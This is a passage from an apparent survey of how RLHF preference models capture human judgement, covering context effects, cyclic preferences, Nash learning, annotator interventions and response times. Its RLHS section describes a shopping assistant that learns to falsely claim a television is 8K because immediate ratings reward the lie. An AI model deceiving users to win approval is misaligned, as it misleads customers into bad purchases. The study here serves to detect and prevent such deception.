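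People seem to distort stated probabilities outside gambling too. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed online workers forecasts of rain and loan repayment. For some workers, they adjusted the probabilities to cancel the distortion. With the value they used, $\gamma = 0.71$, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so a system should state 90% when the true chance is about 79%. These workers' decisions, such as whether to cancel an outdoor activity, followed the model's predictions significantly more closely than with any of the other forecasts. Their reported trust in the model did not change.

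Annotators of chatbot answers see no probabilities, and can at best get a rough sense of what a model tends to write by reading many answers. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learn the odds of a gamble by trying it repeatedly often choose as if they give rare outcomes too little weight, the reverse of what humanline assumes. An annotator who judges only one answer may have no sense of the model's probabilities to distort.

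In a smaller, feasible experiment, researchers could show people 50 model answers to the same prompt, ask how often different kinds of answer appeared, and fit a curve to the replies. They could then train models with humanline sampling at the fitted $\gamma$ and at other values, including 1. If the fitted value gave no advantage, human perception would be a poor explanation of the method's success. The instruction-following results cannot settle this because a reward model supplied the labels and another model judged the answers.

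### Gains without a human judge

The mathematics experiment relied even less on human judgement. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with GRPO, using a program to reward correct answers and proper formatting. Ordinary online training sampled new answers at every step. When they instead sampled 64 times as many answers every 64 steps, the model did significantly worse. Humanline GRPO closed the gap within 1,000 steps, and after 1,600 steps it and the online version both solved 59.3% of the test problems. The reference policy had to stay fixed for 12 to 24 steps at a time, because syncing it at every step made training collapse.

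Liu and colleagues accept that human utility seems irrelevant to whether an answer is correct. They suggest that perceptual biases may still help because a model reasons in language, a human abstraction. That suggestion is too vague to test, and it doesn't explain why a distortion measured with monetary gambles should help a model solve equations. It also changes the original claim, which was about how much a person values the output they receive. Answers up to 64 steps old come from a policy that has since changed, and both syncing and clipping limit how strongly training reacts to that change. PPO's designers introduced clipping to keep training stable, and that stabilizing effect can also explain the result in mathematics.

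## Modelling heuristics, context effects and cyclic preferences

RePO and KTO change what an answer's score means, but each answer still has one score, whatever the annotator compares it with. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) reviews a 1954 result by Gérard Debreu that, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, justifies a single score only for people who meet certain conditions of rationality. Psychologists have described several habits that break those conditions. People may count how many points favour each option, change their minds about two options when a third appears, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

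### Editing the facts, then adding them up

The kidney-allocation models of Cousins and colleagues have two stages. A learned rule edits each fact about a patient, then a fixed rule combines the results. An editing rule might record only whether a patient has dependents and not how many, ignore past crimes, or give each extra year of life less credit than the one before.

This structure follows from four axioms about $H(x_1,x_2)$, the probability that a person chooses patient $x_1$ over patient $x_2$:

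- **Complementarity.** The order in which the patients appear makes no difference, so $H(x_1,x_2) = 1 - H(x_2,x_1)$.
- **Weak transitivity.** The probabilities for $x_1$ against $x_2$ and for $x_2$ against $x_3$ are enough to work out the probability for $x_1$ against $x_3$.
- **Codomain span.** For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival who would give that probability.
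- **Noninteractive compositionality.** The effects of changing two features separately are enough to work out the effect of changing both.

Together they imply that

$$H(x_1,x_2) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i \big[h_i(x_1^{(i)}) - h_i(x_2^{(i)})\big]\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the editing rule for feature $i$ and $\sigma$ is a symmetric S-shaped curve. If the curve is logistic, the second stage is the Bradley–Terry model. A looser version of the last axiom allows some features to affect how the person edits the others.

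Suppose someone gives a patient 0 points for no dependents, 1.8 for one and 2 for two, plus 0.5 for each decade of life gained. A patient who has two dependents and would gain one decade scores 2.5, and a patient who has one dependent and would gain three decades scores 3.3. The patient with two dependents then has a 31% chance of getting the kidney. A linear rule that gave 1 point per dependent would score both patients at 2.5 and predict an even split.

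The formula still gives each patient a single score. Cousins and colleagues write that weak transitivity does not assume this, which is true of that axiom alone, but their theorem shows that the first three axioms together do. The model can therefore express thresholds and diminishing returns, but not every heuristic they discuss. One of these is tallying, in which a person picks whichever option is better on more features. Take three patients:

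| Patient | Dependents | Decades of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 4 |

A beats B on dependents and life gained, B beats C on dependents and waiting time, and C beats A on life gained and waiting time. Someone who tallies, choosing whichever option wins on more features, therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Cousins and colleagues simulated five decision-makers, and the two-stage model predicted four of them better than the baselines did, but not the one who only tallied.

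### A readable rule and the rule a person uses

The human choices came from two earlier studies by Boerstler and colleagues, with 15 and 40 participants. Each participant judged 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days. After removing repeated pairs and sessions with failed attention checks, Cousins and colleagues had about 383 choices per person from the first study and 330 from the second. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices, using 70% for training and the rest for testing.

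| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift diffusion | 89% | 88% | – |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Bradley–Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

(Drift diffusion is a psychological model in which evidence builds up until it triggers a choice. It also needs response times, which the simulated choices lacked.)

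The Bradley–Terry baseline in Study Two did poorly because of how its small neural network scored the patients. Logistic regression and the two-stage model in the table also apply the logistic function to a difference between scores, and they did much better, so the baseline's low figure is not evidence against the Bradley–Terry formula.

On human choices, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression. Its advantage is that people can read it. In the model fitted to one participant, P4, a patient's first dependent counted for a lot and the second for little, and extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependents.

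This doesn't show that P4 reasoned that way. The model predicted 78% of P4's choices and logistic regression predicted 76%, a difference within the variation between random splits of the data. No patient had more than two dependents, so a threshold would look much like steeply diminishing returns. The researchers also required every editing rule to run in one direction and allowed only one feature to affect how the model edited the others. Under those constraints, the fitted model will look like a simple rule even if the person didn't use one.

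The simulated choices are a better test of the method because the researchers knew the true rules. One simulated decision-maker gave patients one point for having any dependents and one point for having waited more than six years. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds, which were hard to see in the logistic regression or the decision tree. It also needed fewer choices than the other models to become accurate. This advantage was largest on the simulated decision-makers, most of whom followed rules that the model can express.

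Participants in Keswani and colleagues' interviews described using thresholds, which is separate evidence that some people use them. To connect the two lines of evidence, researchers could ask people like P4 how they decided, or test them on patients with five dependents. Cousins and colleagues also say that the axioms describe the process a person would ideally follow. That may be the right thing to model if the aim is to learn what someone values, but describing how she chose is a different aim.

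### How a third option changes a choice

Suppose 60% of travellers prefer hotel A, rated 9.0 at $180 a night, to hotel B, rated 7.0 at $120. A booking site then adds a third hotel. Psychologists have named three effects this can have, and in each of the following cases B becomes more popular relative to A.

| Third hotel | Effect | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 6.5 at $130 | Attraction | The new hotel is worse than B in both respects but cheaper than A, and it makes B more popular |
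| Rated 5.0 at $60 | Compromise | B is now the middle option, which makes it more appealing |
| Rated 8.9 at $177 | Similarity | The new hotel is almost the same as A and takes most of its customers from A |

With three options, the Bradley–Terry model makes each option's share proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the ratio of A's share to B's stays at 60 to 40 whatever else is on the list. If the third hotel is nearly identical to A, the model predicts shares of about 37.5% for each of them and 25% for B. But travellers who want a cheap hotel have no reason to switch from B, so its share should stay close to 40%.

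De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice*, build on a theory by the psychologist Andrew Howes and colleagues in which such choices are sensible. A traveller has stable preferences but can't work out exactly what each hotel is worth to her. She has two kinds of imperfect information:

- a rough estimate of each hotel's overall value, with random error
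- a comparison of each pair of hotels on each feature, which tells her which is higher or that they are about equal, and is occasionally wrong.

She then chooses the hotel with the highest expected value given everything she has noticed. Weighing price against quality is hard, but she can easily see that B is both cheaper and better than the hotel at $130. Suppose that hotels' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that she knows nothing else. Her best estimate for any hotel is 0.5. Once she learns that B is better than some other hotel, her estimate for B rises to 0.67, while her estimate for A stays at 0.5.

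Calculating the choice probabilities exactly would mean summing over every combination of things a person might have noticed. De Peuter and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to estimate the expected values and another to predict the choice. They call the result CRCS. A second version, LC-CRCS, also learns from data how the average features of the options on display change the weight people give each feature. The existing LCL model also learns these changes but includes no theory of how people perceive options.

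They tested the models on four sets of human choices. The table shows how much each model reduced the prediction loss compared with Bradley–Terry.

| Choices | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 3.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Two voting districts | 3.7% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Six cars | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Three properties | 2.9% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

These gains are modest, and the hotel and property data came from experiments designed to produce context effects. On the district and car data, LCL predicted choices better than CRCS, so a flexible model without the psychological theory sometimes did better than a model based on that theory alone.

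The voting-district comparisons most closely resemble preference training, because people saw the districts in pairs and chose the more compact one, with no third option to influence them. CRCS can still differ from Bradley–Terry on pairs, because comparing features one by one favours the option that is better on more features, much as tallying does.

The models differed far more in the preferences they inferred for the same districts. Small groups of people had separately ranked six sets of districts. The rank correlation between these rankings and the inferred scores was 0.16 for Bradley–Terry, 0.29 for LCL and 0.62 for CRCS, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Bradley–Terry therefore put about 58% of the pairs in the same order as the groups did, and CRCS about 81%.

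The researchers did not use the rankings to fit the models, so this result bears directly on whether a more human-like model helps a developer learn what people want. It also shows that two models can predict choices about equally well and infer quite different preferences. But there were only six sets of rankings. De Peuter and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, which a Wilcoxon test on six sets can't give, so they presumably counted their 25 repeated fits as separate observations. They also gave CRCS prior assumptions about its parameters, based on their understanding of the model, and found that some constraint of this kind was essential for good agreement.

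CRCS also learned quickly. With the property data, the researchers let each model choose up to 25 questions to ask each of 75 participants, then tested how well it predicted their other choices. Both versions of CRCS were significantly more accurate than the other models from the first question onwards. This supports Cho's argument that a correct account of judgement reduces the number of judgements needed, at least for choices that strongly show the effects built into the model.

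De Peuter and colleagues leave language models to future work. CRCS needs a list of features for each option, which chatbot answers don't come with, and it doesn't model the work of reading and interpreting the answers. Features like those Movva and colleagues extracted from preference datasets might fill part of this gap. Context effects would also depend on how developers collect the labels. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, so a bad answer could have improved the rank of a slightly better one that resembled it. When annotators see only two answers at a time, there is no third answer to influence their choice.

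### Preferences that go round in a circle

In 1969 Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to make individual people's preferences cycle. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Average payoff | $1.46 | $1.58 | $1.69 | $1.77 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each chance of winning as a shaded slice of a wheel. The slices for neighbouring gambles look nearly the same, so someone might ignore the difference and go by the prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the slices for a and e are clearly different, so the same person might go by the chance and prefer e to a. Tversky gave 18 students a preliminary test, picked the eight who seemed most likely to behave this way, and had them choose from each pair 20 times. Several showed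 the predicted cycle.

Statisticians have disputed what this shows. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that the results of many such experiments fit people whose preferences are consistent at any one moment but change over time. Suppose someone ranks three options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B otherwise. She prefers A to B two-thirds of the time, B to C two-thirds of the time, and C to A two-thirds of the time. Her choice rates form a cycle, although she never holds cyclic preferences. (A group of people with fixed but different rankings can produce the same rates.)

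### Replacing the score with a direction

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a preference model that can represent cycles. It gives each answer a vector $v$ instead of a single number, and compares two answers with

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \langle R\,v_i,\, v_j\rangle, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Pr(y_i \succ y_j) = \sigma\big(s(y_i \succ y_j)\big)$$

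The matrix $R$ turns a vector by 90 degrees. If both vectors have length 1, the score of answer $i$ against answer $j$ is the sine of the angle from $v_i$ to $v_j$. If three answers sit at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each scores $\sin 120° = 0.866$ against the next and wins with probability $\sigma(0.866) = 0.70$, and the third answer beats the first by the same margin. If every vector instead has the form $(r, 1)$, the score reduces to $r_i - r_j$, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

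The full model uses several such planes and learns from the prompt how much weight to give each one. Tripling a plane's weight raises the probability in the example from 0.70 to 0.93. The model takes little compute to use because it processes each answer only once. A network that processes answers two at a time would need 4,950 passes to compare every pair among 100 answers, and its result can depend on which answer comes first.

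To test their model, Zhang and colleagues constructed four datasets from UltraFeedback in which preferences cycle across criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Their model predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model got about 62% right on three of the datasets and 50% on the fourth. They compare this to random guessing, but no single score could get more than 67% right, because any ranking of three answers must get at least one choice in a cycle wrong. The test shows that the model can learn cycles built into the data. UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model, so the results don't show that people's preferences cycle.

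The model also raised the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Cyclic preferences can't explain these gains, because each test item has a prompt with one better and one worse answer, and a model that gives each answer a single score could get every item right. The extra dimensions may have made the network easier to train.

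Zhang and colleagues then used the model to train Llama 3 8B Instruct. Llama generates several answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those with a high average score against the others. In the example, each of the three answers would win one comparison and lose one by the same amount, so all three averages would be zero and training would not raise the probability of any of them.

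They compared the trained policies with ones trained on a Bradley–Terry reward model, using two training methods, two sizes of preference model and three rounds of training. Their model gave a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 comparisons, but a lower length-corrected win rate in 10 of them. The policies trained on it wrote longer answers in every comparison, by 65% in one case, so length probably accounts for much of the uncorrected gain.

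### What to aim for when no answer is best

If every answer loses to some other answer 70% of the time, a developer can't train the policy to give the best one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead look for a policy that no other policy can beat:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \Pr(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $\Pr(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its policy. For the three answers in the example, the solution gives each one a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against any rival. A policy that gave answer 1 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time would win only 45% of its comparisons against a rival that always gave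 answer 3, because answer 3 beats answer 1.

Munos and colleagues add the usual KL penalty to both sides, which guarantees exactly one equilibrium. Reaching it is harder than maximising a score, because a policy that trains against its own latest version can cycle. When it gives answer 1 too often, training shifts it towards answer 3, then answer 2, then answer 1 again. The average of all past policies would converge, but storing that many copies of a language model is impractical.

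Their algorithm, Nash-MD, has the policy compete against a blend of itself and the reference policy:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\Pr(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ the strength of the KL penalty. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium if it can assign any probability to any answer, which a real network can't quite do. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies with a limited set of parameters. Its analysis suggests that plain self-play may be unstable, and it proposes a more stable method for training language models.

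Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD by training models to summarise text and using Google's PaLM 2 to compare the summaries. The best Nash-MD policy beat one trained with ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time, while plain self-play beat RLHF only 48.9% of the time. The researchers do not claim that their approach is superior, because the Nash policies learned from a preference model and the RLHF policy from a separate reward model, and one of these models may have been better than the other.

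Whether a developer should want the equilibrium depends on what causes the cycle. Someone choosing between Tversky's gambles might always pick the larger prize, except between a and e, where she picks the better chance of winning. The equilibrium offers her a, b and e a third of the time each, which pays $1.63 on average, while always offering e would pay $1.83. If she cares about money, her cycle comes from ignoring small differences in the chance of winning rather than from taste, and the equilibrium gives her the worst gamble, a, a third of the time. The case for mixing is stronger when people disagree, because each answer then suits some of them. Munos and colleagues use an example of that kind to argue for their approach.

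### Looking for these patterns in judgements of answers

Evidence from gambles, hotels and voting districts doesn't show how often annotators' preferences cycle when they compare chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues built their cycles from AI ratings, and Munos and colleagues leave open whether individuals have cyclic preferences at all. Their summarisation results contain a cycle among three of the trained models, but PaLM 2 was the judge, and each win in the cycle was by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. One of the Nash-MD policies beat all 13 other models, so this set of models still had a best option.

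Ordinary preference datasets are a poor place to look for cyclic preferences. No cycle can appear if a prompt has only one pair of answers. With three answers and one label for each pair, some cycles will appear by chance, because an annotator who finds the answers equally good and picks at random will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Tversky repeated each choice 20 times for this reason, but people are likely to recognise a chatbot answer they have already judged and repeat their earlier choice.

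Context effects would be easier to measure. Researchers could show one group of annotators two answers, show another group the same two plus a worse version of one of them, and compare how often each group prefers each original answer. If the rates differ, a developer who asks annotators to rank several answers at once will get different labels from one who asks about pairs.

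## Collecting feedback that fits the preference model

Developers usually collect labels first and then choose a preference model to fit them. They can also choose the model first and change how they collect labels to fit it, for example by rewording the question, waiting until annotators know how things turned out, or recording how long each choice takes. Some of these changes cost almost nothing, while others can double the price of a label.

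### Changing how annotators judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and three colleagues tried to make people judge by partial return or by regret. They reused the delivery grid from Knox and colleagues' experiment and again taught participants the rewards before asking them to compare short routes. The researchers tried three interventions:

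- They displayed each route's partial return or regret on the screen, labelled "score" or "opportunity cost", without telling participants to use it.
- They taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them.
- They replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judging by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judging by regret.

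The table shows how often people's choices matched those the target model would make without its random errors. The first figure in each pair is for the control group and the second for the group that received the intervention.

| Intervention | People per group | Target: partial return | Target: regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
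| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers worked well, but a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward function and would not need annotators. Training people is more practical, but the researchers also changed the question for trained participants, asking which path had the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score". Answering this depends more on arithmetic than on preference, so the result mainly shows that people can learn the arithmetic.

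In the new task, participants trained on the delivery grid judged a spaceship's routes, with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. The regret group found it harder to focus and rated themselves worse at the calculation, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. The control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time, which also left less room for improvement.

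Rewording the question is the easiest intervention, but its effects are hard to predict. In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Asking about "better decision-making" did not significantly change how well people's choices fitted regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" made the choices fit regret significantly better, although the researchers had meant it to make people judge by expected outcomes. A developer should therefore test a new question on a few annotators before using it on thousands.

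The smaller experiments need repeating. Each group had nine or ten people, who each made about 50 choices, and the significance tests treated those choices as separate observations, so one or two unusual people could have had a large effect on the results. The researchers also discarded data from 19 of the 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment, because those people failed a comprehension test or preferred a route that hit a sheep. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in ways other than their training.

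Reward functions learned from the influenced choices usually produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's choices. The clearest exception was training in partial return, probably because the random pairs included too few routes that ended early. Training participants also doubled the cost per label from 7.5 cents to 15 cents, before counting the discarded data, because they earned $7.50 for a session with training and $3.75 for one without. The extra cost per label would fall if trained annotators judged thousands of pairs.

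### Does this bend people to fit the algorithm?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their interventions try to change only how a person uses her reward function to choose, not the function itself. This is their reply to the objection that training people to suit an algorithm seems backwards, because the algorithm is supposed to learn what people want. They add that developers might want people to follow a particular model even if a perfect description of human judgement existed, because some models need less data or have better guarantees.

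The reply is convincing for the delivery grid, because the researchers gave participants the reward function and could check the results against it. Nobody knows an annotator's reward function for chatbot answers, so nobody can check that it has stayed the same. Suppose an annotator compares two AI agents that are each halfway through negotiating a refund. One has secured $20 but insulted the shop's staff, who were about to offer $100. If she is asked only about immediate outcomes, she has to ignore the likely loss of the larger refund, and the algorithm cannot recover that information from her answer.

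The participants' opinions are another reason not to push people towards partial return. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on the delivery grid gave the regret rule an average of 6.3 and the partial-return rule 4.2. In every control group that allowed the comparison, choices matched regret better than partial return. In most of these choices, both routes started in the same place on a map without chance events, where regret and bootstrapped return make the same predictions. The results therefore suggest that people naturally look ahead, but they aren't evidence that people compare each route with the best one.

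Even a neutral question can still affect people's judgement. Lauren Treiman and colleagues, cited in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train an AI system. A more promising idea from the same paper is to collect several datasets with different questions. A developer would learn more this way than by pushing everyone towards a single rule. For example, people asked about outcomes would prefer winning a lottery to losing it, but if asked about decisions, they would call the ticket a bad purchase.

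### Waiting for the consequences

An evaluator who rates advice as soon as she reads it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can mislead her. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens next and shows the evaluator the result before asking for feedback.

Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can learn about the products only by asking the assistant. The researchers score her purchase as follows:

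- −1 if the product does not meet her requirement
- 0 if she buys nothing
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid, if her purchase is suitable.

Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television and would score a purchase 0.8 if the television is 8K and −1 if it is not. If the assistant falsely claims that one model is 8K and she becomes 95% sure of it, she expects a score of 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.71. She is satisfied, so training on a rating she gives at this point rewards the lie. If she instead rates the assistant after learning that the television is not 8K, her rating reflects the actual score of −1, and training no longer rewards the lie.

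The simulator, which Liang and colleagues call a world model, does not have to be perfectly accurate. They can leave the conversation out of its prompt, so the assistant cannot influence the simulated outcome by exaggerating. A simulator that is wrong about televisions will still reward some bad advice, but it gives the assistant no incentive to deceive the customer.

The researchers trained assistants based on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customer and supplied the preferences. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose during training while the true value of its decisions fell. Both rose when the larger model was given the outcome before it provided feedback.

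Two hundred participants then tested two of the finished shopping assistants. Some used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and the rest used one trained with simulated outcomes. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate in the table comes from that last choice and is unrelated to the formula for regret.

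| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, although one assistant led people to much worse decisions. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because no person supplied a training label. The task was also unusually easy to simulate, since a television either has 8K resolution or does not, and nobody could simulate the effects of advice about a divorce as confidently.

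Waiting for the outcome also changes what the label measures. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people rated a doctor's decision as worse when the patient died, even though the doctor had known the same facts in both cases. Judges who see one outcome may therefore rate good advice poorly when bad luck follows it. Such ratings suit a preference model based on outcomes, such as partial return, but are a poor fit for one based on regret, which is supposed to ignore luck. Showing judges several simulated outcomes for each piece of advice could reduce the problem, but would take more computation and more reading.

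### Timing each choice

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold $a$ in either direction. If $u$ is the strength of the preference, the probability of choosing the preferred option and the average decision time are

$$\Pr(\text{preferred option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

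The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of $2au$, so the standard account of choices stays the same and the second formula adds a prediction about time. With a threshold of 2, three preferences of different strength would look like this:

| Strength $u$ | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 3.7 seconds |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 1.3 seconds |
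| 3 | 99.999% | 0.7 seconds |

Suppose an annotator typically takes 1.3 seconds to choose between one pair of answers and 0.7 seconds to choose between another. For each pair, she would pick the same answer almost every time, so even 100 repetitions would probably not show which preference was stronger. The response times show that her preference is about twice as strong for the pair she decides faster.

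Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, turn this into a simple estimator. They count a choice as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, then divide the average choice by the average decision time. The result is $u/a$, which is enough to rank the options if the threshold stays the same. In their analysis, decision times add the most information when preferences are strong and little when they are weak.

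They tested the estimator on problems built from three datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, then simulated an algorithm that had limited time with that person to find their favourite option. The algorithm made fewer mistakes when it used decision times. But the simulated people followed the fitted model exactly, so the tests could not show what happens when real people depart from it.

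Reading time is a bigger obstacle with chatbot answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that people need a constant amount of time to take in the options, and subtracting it made little difference in their simulations. But someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds for a 300-word answer, and differences in length, difficulty and attention would hide a one-second difference in decision time. Li, Zhang and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers' attention can vary.

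Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption: within a group of similar comparisons, a faster choice reflects a stronger preference. A group might contain one annotator's choices between texts of similar complexity. Their loss ranks the choices in each group by speed and compares this ranking with the score gaps that the reward model predicts. For a fast choice with gap $s_1$ and a slow one with gap $s_2$, training maximises

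$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

If the gaps are 2 for the fast choice and 1 for the slow one, the result is 0.49, and if the gaps are swapped, it is 0.22. The Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases, because it adds one term for each gap regardless of which choice was faster. When a group contains only one choice, the new loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, so a developer can mix timed and untimed data.

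In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61–83% of the data, and a control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the timing information. In their language-model experiment, they measured preference strength by annotator agreement rather than response times, so it does not show that response times work for chatbot answers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), by Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, also develops loss functions for timed choices.

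Response times might also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% mildly prefer answer A, with a strength of 1, and 40% strongly prefer answer B, with a strength of 3. With a threshold of 2, A wins 59% of the choices, but the average preference favours B by 0.6. Researchers could detect this from the recorded times, because A's supporters take 1.9 seconds on average and B's take 0.7.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. Their estimator gives faster choices more weight. They assume that everyone has the same threshold, which they estimate from the response times. If thresholds differ, a careless annotator who decides quickly will look like someone with strong opinions. Comparing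 times only within each annotator avoids this, but the developer needs to know who made each choice.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money immediately and a larger one later. They treated the choices as anonymous and tried to recover the average of the preferences fitted to each person. With 5,000 choices, the direction of their estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with this target, where 1 is a perfect match. The standard Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off at about 0.993 or 0.994. The improvement is consistent with their theory, but small.

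None of these studies timed people comparing chatbot answers. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times, although recording them would take little work. A quick choice does not necessarily show a strong preference, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer can decide quickly without caring much about the result.

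### Recording who wrote each answer

Regret-based methods such as PPL and RePO also require information about how the model that wrote an answer was likely to continue it. Developers should therefore store the model's name and version, the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, and the probability of each token. Pairs of 500-token answers to 100,000 prompts contain 100 million tokens, so storing their probabilities at four bytes each would take about 400 megabytes.

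Saving token probabilities while the model writes is much easier than calculating them later, because a company may have withdrawn the model by then. The saved probabilities should reflect the sampling settings, such as temperature. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. The developer should store 69% and 31%, because the behaviour policy is the one that wrote the text.

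An AI agent's record also contains text that the agent did not write, such as web pages and customers' replies, and those tokens should not count as the agent's choices. Answers that people wrote or edited have no token probabilities, so a developer would have to use an approximation such as RePO_det for them.

The approximation may be good enough for ordinary chat, since RePO_det kept most of RePO's advantage over DPO. PPL's robot experiments give a better reason to keep the records, because performance fell substantially when the researchers ignored which policy had produced which data in a mixed dataset. However, the probabilities describe the agent, not the annotator. Dandekar found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their preferences, so a developer should also record what annotators were told about the agent and who they expected to continue its work.

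### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, and they supplied the labels in several studies whose methods are said to model human judgement more closely. GPT-5-mini supplied RePO's chat labels, for example, and a Llama model supplied the labels for the shopping assistants. Whether AI judges are a good substitute depends on what the labels are for. A developer who wants to know which answer is correct may prefer a judge without human biases, but testing a model of human judgement requires a judge that also makes human mistakes.

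In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict what people do in psychological experiments. They assembled Psych-201, a dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions and everything the person saw. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to each response, then compared models before and after post-training.

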